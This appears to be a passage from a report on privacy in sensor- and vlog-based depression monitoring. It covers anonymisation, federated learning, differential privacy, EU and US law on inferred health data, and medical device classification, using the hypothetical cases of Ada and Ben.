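Even the simplest sensors become revealing when combined. *TRACE* (2026) describes a studio flat with 8 motion sensors, 12 door or cupboard contacts and 4 smart plugs, whose software labels activities such as sleeping, using the bathroom and leaving home. Removing a few sensors may protect privacy less than it seems to, because the time of day can supply some of the missing information. Movement in the hall at 3 am, for example, probably means a trip to the toilet, even if the bathroom has no sensor. *Integrating Temporal Context into Streaming Data for Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that information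 about time improved recognition most in the homes with fewer sensors.

Kadem and colleagues describe millimetre-wave radar systems that can detect breathing and heartbeat in the dark and through clothing. In a shared bedroom, such radar could reveal far more than a motion detector does.

Wi-Fi has a further problem, which is that people other than the operator may be able to use it for monitoring. Phones and laptops regularly send feedback to a router on how its signal is reaching them, so that it can aim the signal better. According to *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026), this feedback is unencrypted, and anyone in range can capture it with an ordinary laptop and free software. *Path to Diversity* (2026) cites attempts to use it to count people and infer who they are. The method's limited spatial resolution would prevent a neighbour from seeing Ada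 in detail, but no promise by her monitoring company would stop the neighbour from trying to monitor her.

People don't always find camera-free monitoring private. Civitarese and colleagues used no cameras or microphones, yet only 30% of those they invited agreed to take part. Some disliked the look of the devices, and others saw a threat to their privacy or didn't want guests to know about the monitoring. Many who joined refused to share their location outdoors.

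A camera can be more private than motion sensors. Kadem and colleagues describe systems that record only depth, so that a person appears as a shape, and others that analyse video locally without sending it anywhere. If a depth camera in Ada's hall reported only falls and stored nothing, the company would learn less about her from it than from three years of motion logs.

### Keeping the data at home

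Processing data inside the home protects Ada from a breach at the company, provided the raw data stays in the home. In the Milan project, a small computer in each home stores the readings but uploads them every night to a server run by the hospital. Technicians can also connect to the home equipment remotely to fix faults. Remote access would be useful in Ada's flat too, but it could also let someone copy the log or install software that sends more of it out. Storing the log at home also doesn't hide it from the people who live there, so Ada's husband can read it if he can open the app.

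The home computer could send a weekly summary instead, which would hide the times of individual bathroom visits. But a year of summaries could still show when Ada fell ill, went away or started sleeping badly. Deleting the raw readings after a day or two limits what a thief or a court could get, and the software could keep a running average to compare her with her usual pattern. But deletion also removes the evidence Ada might need to show that an alert was wrong.

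### Taking the name off

The Milan researchers replace names with codes that clinicians at the hospital can link back to patients. The codes protect participants from a curious analyst, but they can't hide Ada's identity from the person who is supposed to phone her.

Removing data doesn't reliably prevent identification. Ganesh and colleagues cut a collection of handwritten digits to about a fifth of its size, and an attacker who already had the originals could still match nearly every one. Removing the most distinctive details first more than halved this risk for the same loss of accuracy. Hiding someone in a group doesn't conceal their diagnosis if everyone in the group shares it, because an attacker can learn it without knowing which record is theirs, as Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*.

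Software can hide a speaker's identity in a voice recording and still detect depression from it. In *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data*, Cui, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of disguising recordings. After they converted the voices of 52 Chinese speakers into other people's voices, a speaker-matching program had an error rate of 44.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy for detecting depression, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell only from 78.2% to 77.3%.

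The team also replaced recordings of Italian interviews with a synthetic voice reading the transcripts. Balanced accuracy in detecting depression was 85.3% with the original recordings and 89.6% with the synthetic ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When participants had all read the same text aloud, switching to a synthetic voice reduced balanced accuracy from 69.9% to 51.6%, close to guessing. This is probably because the interviewees' words gave signs of depression, while in the reading task only the voice differed between speakers.

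This would help a hospital share recordings with researchers, and it might have been a better choice for LMVD, which shares vloggers' raw audio. It would protect Ben less, because anyone could search for his words and find the original vlog.

### Sharing the model instead of the data

In federated learning, each participant's device trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends only the model changes to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. Ada's room log would stay in her flat while the software learned from it.

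A "participant" in federated learning can, however, be much bigger than a flat. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (Kalpande, Shirke and Lone, 2026) used phone data from 167 students in six countries to predict whether their mood was positive, neutral or negative. It treated each country as one participant, so the design would let a national server hold every local student's raw data.

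The best model, which was federated, had an AUC of 0.744 and beat models trained on pooled data in five of the six countries. But the pooled models could use only the signals available in every country, whereas the federated model also used each country's extra signals. Its advantage may therefore come from using more data about each student, which would not support data minimisation.

*Privacy and personalisation* simulates a smart-home system with a separate local model for each of 89 people with Parkinson's disease, who had worn a movement sensor on the lower back. These were combined into a federated model, whose estimates of symptom severity were off by 10.22 points on average, compared with 10.43 for a model trained on pooled data. But the federated model was underfitted, meaning it had learned too little from its training data, so the similar error is only mildly encouraging. Results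 for depression are also mixed. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) mentions a speech study in which accuracy fell.

The raw data can also be exposed. Staab and colleagues cite attacks that recovered complete training examples from the model changes a participant sent back. Kalpande and colleagues acknowledge that their system offers no formal guarantee against such leaks.

### What differential privacy promises

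Differential privacy does offer a formal guarantee. It adds carefully measured randomness so that the result of an analysis hardly depends on any one person's record. Suppose X and X′ are two datasets that differ only in Ada's row. A program A is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs O:

Pr[A(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(X′) ∈ O] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) limits how much Ada's row can change the chance of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Smaller values mean more privacy. If δ is zero, changing her row can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely when ε is 0.1, and about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) cites guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, under which ε values up to 1 count as strong privacy.

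That protection can make the data much less useful. In *GraMFedDHAR* (2025), activity-recognition software was more than 95% accurate without added noise, about 90% accurate at an ε of 2.5 and barely 50% accurate at 0.1. *C-AAE* (2025) tested noise on activity data from 24 people. The noise reduced a program's ability to recognise the person to the level of guessing only at an ε of 0.1, where the program identified the activity correctly only about 23% of the time.

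Privacy protection can reduce performance less when the data is text. *Fed-XLM-R*, a federated system that sorts mental-health messages by urgency, performed within 0.5% of ordinary training at an ε of 1. It applies the privacy protection to a small add-on to an existing language model, so it probably has much less to learn from private messages than a model built from scratch.

A product can also claim differential privacy with a value of ε too large to guarantee much privacy. *Class-Aware Adaptive Differential Privacy in Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Fall Detection* (2026) reports that ε falls from 13.5 to 1.3 as noise increases, and the setting chosen for one dataset corresponds to 13.5. At that value, including one person's data could make a result up to about 730,000 times as likely, though a real attacker might learn much less than this limit allows.

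The usual form of differential privacy also lets the company collect everyone's raw data before it trains the model. As Staab and colleagues explain, it protects against people who later examine the model. Training this way takes more data than ordinary training to reach the same accuracy, so a company could improve its privacy guarantee by monitoring more homes.

Above all, differential privacy can't protect the person the system is meant to flag. It can stop a model from revealing whether Ada's data helped train it, but an alert about Ada must use her data. Suppose a company applied the guarantee to the alert itself, with δ at zero, and accepted false alarms for 20% of people without depression. It could then flag at most 22% of depressed people at an ε of 0.1, and at most 54% at an ε of 1. To reach the 80% sensitivity of the earlier example, it would need an ε of about 1.4 for a single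 alert, and the privacy loss would build up with every weekly score.

### Cutting Ada's log to one number

A log that records which rooms are active each minute has 10,080 entries a week. Suppose a small computer in Ada's flat uses the log to estimate how long she slept each night, then deletes the day's readings. On Sunday it shows her one figure, her average sleep for the week, which she can send to her son or her doctor, or keep to herself.

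After her hip injury, the figure would fall to 5.5 hours. Nobody would see the broken nights, the waits in the chair or the missed outings. The two-question decision tree couldn't reach a result, because it also needs the share of nights with interruptions. This would prevent the false alarm, but it would also prevent a correct one if she were depressed.

Her doctor would also lose useful detail, such as whether she has trouble falling asleep or wakes too early. If her depression showed up as fewer outings rather than less sleep, the figure would not show it. A fall alarm would have to run separately, since a weekly average would come too late to get her help after a fall.

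| Who | If the company keeps the full log | If Ada gets one weekly figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Whatever the app shows her | Her average sleep, before anyone else sees it |
| Her son | Alerts, and perhaps activity in each room | Only what she sends him |
| The company | Movements in every room, for as long as it keeps them | Whether the equipment is working |
| A thief or court that goes to the company | A copy of the log | No record of her sleep or movements |
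| The computer in the flat | Perhaps a temporary copy | Up to a day of movements, plus past weekly figures |

Some things would still be easy to infer. A week without a figure might mean that Ada was away or in hospital, and a run of low figures would show that something was wrong. The figure might also partly reflect her husband's behaviour. The *Multi-Resident Data Association* paper cites a survey of 46 studies that found no clinical study of ambient sensors that included dedicated validation in realistic shared homes. Separating Ada's data from her husband's would probably require more information about him, which works against minimisation.

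It isn't clear how much worse the single figure would be at detecting depression. The HOPE study, whose best model relied mostly on sleep, was too small to show this. The figure would at least give Ada something to think about or mention to her doctor. But she could get much of that benefit by writing down how she slept, and an operator who took the minimisation test seriously would have to explain why that wasn't enough.

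### Limiting what comes out

Suppose the company adds one line of code that reports "probable depression" if average sleep falls below six hours. The input is still a single number, but the output is now the information most likely to hurt Ada if it reached an insurer or her son. A label based on one number looks just as serious in a file as one based on 10,080, and it may well be wrong more often. Yue and colleagues' software estimated depression in students even after the content of their internet traffic had been deleted.

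So an operator also needs to limit the output. The software could report "you slept 90 minutes less than usual" without calculating a depression score. If it does calculate one, it could show the result to Ada alone, delete it after a week and block exports to other companies. The operator could also ban new uses of old data, such as running the sleep figures through a language model to look for dementia.

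Encryption can enforce part of this. With fully homomorphic encryption, a company's server can analyse data it cannot read, and only Ada's device could decrypt the result. The company would never see her score, but her son still could if he had her password. Staab and colleagues warn that such methods are still impractical for many large systems, though a model that uses only a few sleep figures would be much easier to run.

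Most limits on output depend on the operator keeping its promises. A new owner could use one software update to change the wording of the message or start sending scores to relatives. The owner couldn't recover three years of room-movement records that the home computer had deleted each day, but could start keeping new ones unless someone removed the sensors.

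## Does the law protect an inferred depression as health data?

If a new owner sends Ada's depression scores to her relatives, it may be breaking the law as well as the old company's promise. In the European Union, a company's estimate that Ada is depressed is almost certainly health data, even if it is wrong. In the United States, legal protection depends mainly on who holds the estimate and which state she lives in.

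### What counts as health data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information, including opinions, that relates to an identified or identifiable person. In the Nowak case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. A program's inference about Ada's mood also relates to her, so it is personal data too.

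Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines health data as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health "which reveal information about his or her health status". The regulation's preamble lists disease risk as an example of health data, so a company cannot avoid this definition by reporting "raised risk of depression" instead of "depression".

Health data is one of the special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR, like data on religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Article 9 forbids processing such data unless one of ten exceptions applies. Processing covers almost anything done with data, including calculating it, storing it and passing it on. The operator also needs one of the six ordinary legal grounds in Article 6, such as consent or a contract. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

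### Health data that someone has to work out

The definition leaves open whether data counts as health data when a person or program has to infer someone's health from it. The Court began to answer this in August 2022, in case C-184/20, which concerned anti-corruption rules in Lithuania. The head of a publicly funded body had to declare private interests, and the authorities would have published part of the declaration online, including a partner's name. Readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from that name. The Court held that Article 9 also protects data that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

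In Case C-21/23, decided in October 2024, the Court applied this to health. A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued. Customers had entered their names, delivery addresses and details of the medicines they wanted. The Court ruled that this information was health data, even if the medicine needed no prescription and the customer might be buying it for somebody else. If an order that may be for somebody else counts as health data, a score that a company calculates specifically to find out whether Ada is depressed must count too.

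In case C-252/21, a 2023 ruling about Meta, the Court had already held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A company therefore can't avoid the prohibition by objecting that its score is only a weak guess. This rule is sensible, since a false label can harm Ada as much as a true one.

It is harder to decide when the raw sensor log becomes health data, and the Court hasn't ruled on motion detectors. A log of night-time bathroom visits can plainly reveal illness, and a company that markets its sensors as a health monitor would struggle to argue otherwise. The maker of a smart light bulb has some of the same information because it knows when the bathroom light goes on at night, but it can argue more plausibly that nobody is drawing conclusions about health. That argument is riskier after the Meta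 ruling, which also holds that the prohibition covers the whole dataset if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them.

### Did Ben make his depression public?

One of the ten exceptions covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". The Court read this exception narrowly in the Meta case. Visiting a website about depression doesn't make the visit public. Even pressing a "like" or "share" button makes the information public only if the user has knowingly chosen, through their settings, to show it to an unlimited number of people.

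The videos on Ben's channel pass this test. If he tells viewers in one that he takes antidepressants, a researcher can rely on the exception to record that he said so, but he has never published an estimate of his depression.

Case C-446/21 supports this distinction. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held in 2024 that, even if this made the fact public, Meta couldn't treat the remark as permission to process other data about his sexual orientation that it had obtained from other companies' apps and websites. All the data about Ben, by contrast, comes from videos he posted himself, and a screening company could argue that this makes its case stronger than Meta's. The better view is still that the exception covers only what Ben disclosed, because otherwise publishing a photograph would mean publishing every diagnosis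 that software might infer from a face.

The exception also lifts only the special ban, so the researcher or company still needs an ordinary legal ground. Because it didn't get the data from Ben directly, it must normally tell him within a month that it has his data. A research team can skip individual notices if sending them would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect him in other ways, such as by publishing details of the project. A European team building a dataset like D-Vlog would probably struggle to show that sending notices would take disproportionate effort.

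### Consent, care and research

For a monitor in a private flat, the obvious exception is explicit consent. Ada would have to agree to this particular use of her health data in a clear statement, without pressure, and be able to withdraw her consent as easily as she gave it. Her son can't consent for her just because he pays the subscription. If she has lost capacity, national law determines who can decide for her. The same rules apply to her husband if the system infers anything about his health.

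The care exception lets professionals process health data without explicit consent when they need it for diagnosis, treatment or social care. The processing must be based on law or a contract with a health professional, and the people handling the data must be bound by professional secrecy. If Ada's doctor ordered sensor readings, the doctor could use this exception to process them. A company that sells a monitor to worried families usually couldn't, because it isn't treating anyone. Another exception, for protecting someone's life when they can't consent, could justify sending Ada's location to an ambulance crew after a fall, but it wouldn't cover a weekly score.

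Researchers can process health data without consent if EU or national law allows it and they put safeguards in place, such as replacing names with codes. National laws differ, so a study that is lawful without consent in one member state may need it in another. This exception could cover a university that analyses public vlogs to study how people talk about depression, but it wouldn't let the university give individual results to Ben's employer.

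### Is Ada's son breaking the law?

The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, a man who kept a diary about his mother's illness would need a legal ground for keeping it. It isn't clear whether the exemption covers a son who monitors his mother's flat.

The nearest ruling is the Ryneš case of 2014. A Czech homeowner put up a camera after attacks on his house, and it also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite. The Court held that this wasn't a purely household activity because the camera pointed outwards into public space. The motion detectors inside Ada's flat don't monitor public space, and her son is looking after a close relative. But the flat is her home, not his, and the Court reads the exemption strictly. A court would probably exempt him while he kept the alerts to himself, but it might well not exempt him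 once he showed them to a care home manager or used them in a dispute over her money.

The exemption protects only Ada's son. The GDPR's preamble states that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. A company that designs a depression score, decides how to calculate it and keeps the results is normally a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever determines why and how to process data. So Ada has GDPR rights against the company even if she has none against her son. Other national laws may still apply to him, such as rules against secretly recording conversations.

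### Risk assessments and automated decisions

Before starting, an operator must carry out a data protection impact assessment if the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The GDPR gives large-scale use of health data as an example. European regulators list nine signs of high risk, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. A home depression monitor shows at least four, since it scores people, monitors them systematically, uses sensitive data and often involves vulnerable people. In the assessment, the operator has to describe the system, explain why it is necessary and set out how the risks will be reduced. If a high risk remains, the operator must consult the regulator before starting. It normally doesn't have to publish the assessment, so Ada may never see it.

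Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are narrower for health data, where the operator needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A phone call from Ada's son is not such a decision, but it probably would be one if software automatically cancelled her carer's visits because her mood score looked good.

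Companies used to avoid Article 22 by selling a score and leaving the decision to their customer. In the 2023 case of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it. A monitoring company could therefore fall under the rule if its scores effectively decide which clients a care agency visits. Where Article 22 applies, Ada can also demand an explanation. In a 2025 case about a refused phone contract, the Court ruled that the explanation must be a usable account of how the system treated the person's data, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

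### Who may analyse internet traffic?

The ePrivacy Directive adds rules about communications. Ben's broadband provider must delete or anonymise his traffic data once it no longer needs the data to carry his messages, though it may keep some for billing, and national laws sometimes require longer storage to fight crime. The provider needs his consent to use the data to sell him an additional service. It would therefore need permission under the directive and explicit consent under the GDPR to estimate his mood from his late-night connections.

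This part of the directive applies only to public networks and services, so it may not cover a university that can see traffic on its own closed campus network, like the one in the Missouri study. The GDPR would then be the main source of protection. This part of the directive also doesn't cover YouTube's record of what Ben watched.

Article 5(3) of the directive, known as the cookie rule, requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads information from it, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. Regulators apply it to phones and connected household equipment, which could include a sensor hub in Ada's hall. Its advantage over Article 9 is that it applies whether or not the information is sensitive, so nobody has to prove that a log reveals anything about health.

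### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which it presents as simplification. The part on AI became law in July 2026, but the part on data is still a proposal, so the existing GDPR still applies.

The Commission's most far-reaching idea was that information would no longer count as personal data for an organisation that couldn't reasonably identify the person behind it, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. This built on the Court's September 2025 ruling that pseudonymised data, which carries a code instead of a name, isn't personal data for everybody in every case. The EU's privacy watchdog, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance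 on Digital Omnibus*.

The Council, which represents the 27 governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It kept the current definition but added an article on pseudonymised data that restores part of the Commission's idea. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that such data would not be personal for a third party who can't identify the people in it. If Ada's company sent a software firm six months of her room log under a code, and the firm couldn't find out whose log it was, the firm could train a depression classifier on it outside the GDPR. The GDPR would apply again if the firm passed the log to somebody who could identify her, and would apply throughout if the firm was working on the company's behalf.

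Researchers who share facial measurements from vlogs would find this harder to use, because recipients may be able to match the entries to videos still online.

The Commission proposed a new exception for sensitive "special category" data left over in AI training data. Cornelißen describes the Council's version as narrow. Under that version, the sensitive data may be present only incidentally, and a company that finds it must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the system's answers and away from third parties. Latvia had questioned the whole approach in comments to the Council of the EU, arguing that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

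A developer that trains a chatbot on millions of public videos might rely on this exception for a passing remark Ben made about his insomnia, but a team that searches for "my depression diary" could not, because it is collecting health data on purpose. The exception also wouldn't make it lawful to ask the finished chatbot whether Ben is depressed.

Both institutions also want the GDPR to state that companies may develop and run AI on the ground of "legitimate interest", which requires them to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned but not to ask for consent. For an inferred depression, the operator would still need an exception under Article 9, because legitimate interest is only an ordinary ground under Article 6. The permission is therefore narrower for such data than the blanket permission campaigners describe (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner,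 KI-Training und Co*). The Council would also let people object to any use of their data in AI, whatever the legal ground.

The proposals on research may matter more to Ben. According to Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), no EU law currently defines research in its operative provisions. The Commission proposed a definition for the GDPR that could include work with a commercial aim. The Council's first draft left out that definition, along with changes to personal data and Article 22, and EDRi welcomed the omissions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The October text restored a definition, which The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes as based on principles and linked to exemptions from certain duties.

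If the final definition of research is loose, a start-up could describe testing its depression detector on Ben's channel as research and claim those exemptions. Science Europe, an association of research organisations, argues in its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* that the definition should depend on how the work is done rather than on its expected contribution to innovation. That would protect basic science and make it harder for a company to qualify merely by promising a useful product.

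Some smaller changes would affect what Ada finds out. Companies could more easily refuse data requests they consider unfounded or excessive. They would have to report a breach to the regulator only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The theft of a list of names and depression scores would surely have to be reported. But a company that regards its room logs as harmless could decide not to report a breach, even though the logs show when each flat is empty.

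Any of this could still change. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The European Parliament has not agreed its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The privacy group noyb judged that 248 of the amendments from the centre-right EPP, Parliament's largest group, would weaken privacy, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Parliament, the Council and the Commission can start negotiating a final text only after Parliament has voted.

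In March 2026, lawmakers were aiming for a vote in February 2027, according to Tar's *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws* (2026). EU leaders had asked for agreement sooner, on every pending omnibus by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's June draft of the mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). February now looks optimistic, since *Digital Omnibus*, from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December that Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within the EPP.

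The cookie rule would take longest to change. The Council rejected the Commission's plan to move most of it into the GDPR and would keep Article 5(3), with a clearer list of exemptions. Member states would have 24 months to put the changes into national law. One exemption would let a website count its own visitors without their consent, but only in anonymous totals, so it wouldn't cover estimating how any one visitor feels.

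### Why HIPAA covers the clinic and not the sensor company

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects medical information only when certain organisations hold it, though many Americans assume it protects all their medical information. It covers health insurers, clearing houses that process claims, and providers such as doctors and hospitals that bill electronically, as well as contractors who handle patient data for them.

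Suppose Ada lives in the United States and her doctor prescribes a home monitor, which a company runs for the clinic. HIPAA then protects the words "probable depression" in her file, and the company has to follow it as the clinic's contractor. If her son buys the same monitor online, HIPAA doesn't apply to the company, even though the sensors, the software and the words are identical. It also doesn't apply to her son or to YouTube.

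Information can also lose HIPAA protection when the clinic shares it. If Ada asks the clinic to send her record to a wellbeing app of her choice, the app's copy generally falls outside HIPAA. The clinic may also tell relatives what they need to know to help with her care, provided she agrees or has had a chance to object and hasn't. If the clinic tells her son, HIPAA doesn't restrict whom he tells.

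### What the FTC can do

Outside HIPAA, the main federal protection is the FTC's general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them, as when BetterHelp broke its promise to keep health data private. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to them or to competition.

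The unfairness test suits hidden inferences quite well. If a company sold Ada's depression score to an insurer, she couldn't reasonably have avoided the harm, because she didn't know the score existed. The FTC would also have to show substantial injury, which is easier if she lost her insurance than if she was humiliated. But the agency acts after the event and chooses its cases, and Ada can't sue under this law herself. The law also doesn't generally require a company to ask before estimating someone's mood.

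The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule. It requires companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records to tell customers about a breach within 60 days, and to tell the FTC at the same time if the breach affects 500 people or more. A breach includes sharing data without the customer's authorisation, so a company can break the rule without being hacked. When the agency amended the rule in 2024, it explained that health information can include facts a company infers from other data, such as location and purchases.

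It is doubtful that this helps Ada, because the rule covers only records that someone manages mainly for the person they describe, and a company could argue that it runs its app for her son. The FTC's withdrawal of its policy on health apps and smart devices doesn't change the rule's wording, but it suggests the agency may not enforce the rule keenly.

### Washington's law and others like it

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, comes closest to the European position. It protects information that is linked to a consumer and identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. The definition expressly covers health information that a company derives from non-health data, including with algorithms or machine learning. The act also defines "collect" to include "infer", so a company collects Ada's health data when it calculates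 her depression score, however it obtained the room log.

The company then needs her consent, unless it needs the data to provide something she has requested. Under the act, the request must come from the person whose data it is, so her son's order for a depression monitor doesn't count. She must consent separately before the company shares the score, and selling it requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year. She can ask for a copy, a list of everyone who received it, and its deletion. The company must pass a deletion request on to those recipients.

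The act applies to companies of any size, and residents can sue, but only under the state's consumer protection law. That law requires an injury to business or property, so Ada might have no claim if the company had only frightened or embarrassed her. In the EU she could claim for distress, and the Court has held that even a well-founded fear of misuse after a breach can count as damage.

The act's protection is less certain for Ben, because it excludes information that a person has lawfully made available to the general public. A company would argue that this exclusion covers his vlogs. He could answer that he published videos, not an estimate of his mood. The exclusion also doesn't cover biometric data that a business collects without consent, which might include measurements of his face if they could identify him. The act also excludes research that an ethics board supervises, if the research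 is in the public interest and meets the act's other conditions.

Other states have copied parts of Washington's law. Nevada's law took effect on the same day, but only the state can enforce it. It protects data that a company uses to identify someone's health, so Ada's room log would be ordinary data until somebody tried to learn about her health from it. Connecticut added a similar definition to its privacy law in 2023. Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2025, bans the sale of sensitive data and lets companies collect it only when strictly necessary for a product the consumer requested.

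California's medical confidentiality law covers information about "inferred or diagnosed" mental health conditions, but only when it comes from apps and websites that market themselves as helping people get mental health services. The state's general privacy law treats inferences that a company uses to build a profile as personal information. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences, even if the company drew them from public sources.

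New York's legislature passed a broad health privacy bill in January 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December. In Congress, Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025 to bring HIPAA-style protection to data from apps and wearables. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, as the more general American Privacy Rights Act did in the previous term.

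### Ada and Ben under both systems

In the table, Ada's son bought the monitor from a company, and another company screened Ben's public vlogs without contacting him. Washington State is the American example because its law is among the strongest. In a state with no such law, Ada and Ben would depend largely on the FTC for protection.

| | Ada in the EU | Ada in Washington | Ben in the EU | Ben in Washington |
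|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the inferred depression protected? | Yes, as health data | Yes, as consumer health data | Very probably, although the video is public | Uncertain, because it comes from public videos |
| Who is responsible? | The company, and possibly her son | The company | The screening company | The screening company, if the act applies |
| What permission does the company need? | Her explicit consent | Her consent, unless she asked for the score herself | His explicit consent | His consent, if the act applies |
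| What can the person demand? | A copy, correction and deletion | A copy, a list of recipients and deletion | To be told about it, a copy, correction and deletion | The same as Ada, if the act applies |

The European columns show much stronger protection on paper, but every right in the bottom row except Ben's right to be told depends on asking, and people don't ask for a copy of a score they don't know about. The company that screened Ben is supposed to contact him, but he has no easy way to find out if it hasn't. Correcting an inference is also difficult. Ada can show that her address is wrong, but she might have to see a doctor to disprove "probable depression", and the company could reply that it had only reported a probability.

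### Should the law protect every inference?

The problem with the European approach is that almost any data can reveal something about health. A supermarket receipt might suggest diabetes, and the time at which Ben posts his videos might suggest insomnia. If data counts as health data whenever software could infer an illness from it, Article 9 forbids most ordinary record-keeping unless an exception applies. Companies would then ask for explicit consent to everything, people would agree without reading, and Ada's depression score would get no more attention than her shopping records.

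Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court, took this view in the pharmacy case. He argued that orders for non-prescription medicines shouldn't count as health data because they allow only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about the customer's health, but the Court disagreed. The American legal scholar Daniel Solove goes further and argues that inference has made sensitive categories of data unworkable. He would base regulation on how organisations use data and the harm that use could do, whatever category the data belongs to.

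A law that protected only what people have stated would be simpler, but it would leave predictions unprotected. A company could not store Ada's remark that she feels hopeless, but could store its own estimate that she does. A draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus that leaked in November 2025 would have limited the protection of health data, among other categories, to information that directly reveals the sensitive fact. The Commission dropped the idea before publishing its proposal. The change would have given companies a good reason never to ask anyone how they felt, because only the answers would have been protected.

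Nevada's approach lies in between, treating data as health data when a company uses it to identify someone's health status. This excludes the supermarket receipt but covers the depression score. General-purpose models have made inference too easy for this to be a reasonable compromise. Under a test based on use alone, a company could keep three years of logs that the law doesn't protect as health data, then sell them to a buyer who makes the inference elsewhere.

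A company could also exploit an inference without labelling anyone, much as BetterHelp had Facebook advertise to people who resembled its customers. A use-based law must therefore treat selecting people for a trait as a use of that trait. Washington's definition partly does this by including "proxy" data.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who work on law and ethics at Oxford, proposed a right to reasonable inferences in 2019. Before drawing a high-risk conclusion about somebody, an organisation would have to show why the data is a fair basis for it, why it needs the conclusion and whether the method is accurate. The operator of a home depression monitor would have trouble showing accuracy, and would have to explain that before scoring Ada rather than after she complained.

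The most workable rule would probably treat an estimate of someone's depression as health data from the moment anyone makes it or acts on it, whatever its source and however inaccurate it is. The logs instead need limits on how long companies keep them and whom they may give them to, and those limits shouldn't depend on proving that a log reveals an illness. The cookie rule already applies without such proof, and so does the duty on Ben's broadband provider to delete his traffic data once it has carried his messages.

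## Does a depression monitor need approval as a medical device or a high-risk AI system?

Besides the data protection law that governs what a company does with information about Ada, product law determines whether the company may sell her family a monitor and what it has to prove first. Much depends on the monitor's intended purpose, meaning what its maker says it is for. Regulators look for this in adverts and app-store descriptions as well as in the manual.

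In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that equipment for studying a bodily process is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Brain Products had sued its competitor BioSemi because BioSemi sold equipment for recording the brain's electrical activity without certifying it as a medical device. Under this ruling, scalp electrodes may fall outside device law, even though a thermometer for checking a fever is covered.

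A maker could also change the legal status of the motion detectors on Ada's ceiling by rewriting the advert, without changing the sensors or the software. The entries below are interpretations of EU, British and US rules, not decisions by regulators.

| What the advert promises | Likely status |
|---|---|
| "See how Mum slept this week" | Wellness product |
| "Get a message when Mum's routine changes" | Usually not a medical device, unless the maker links the change to an illness |
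| "Mum's mood this week: 4 out of 10" | Unclear |
| "Spots early signs of depression" | Medical device |

The mood score is hard to classify. A diary that asks Ada about her mood isn't a medical device. But if the maker trained the score on answers to the Geriatric Depression Scale and the app turns red when the score falls below a cutoff, the app is screening for depression, even if the maker calls the result a mood score.

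### Device law in the EU and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease. A company therefore can't avoid the regulation by claiming only to predict who will become depressed. The regulation's preamble excludes software for lifestyle and well-being.

Devices fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk, and Rule 11 determines which class software belongs to. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A score that helps Ada's doctor decide whether she is depressed would be in class IIa at least. If its maker also promised to detect suicide risk, it would find it hard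 to justify class IIa.

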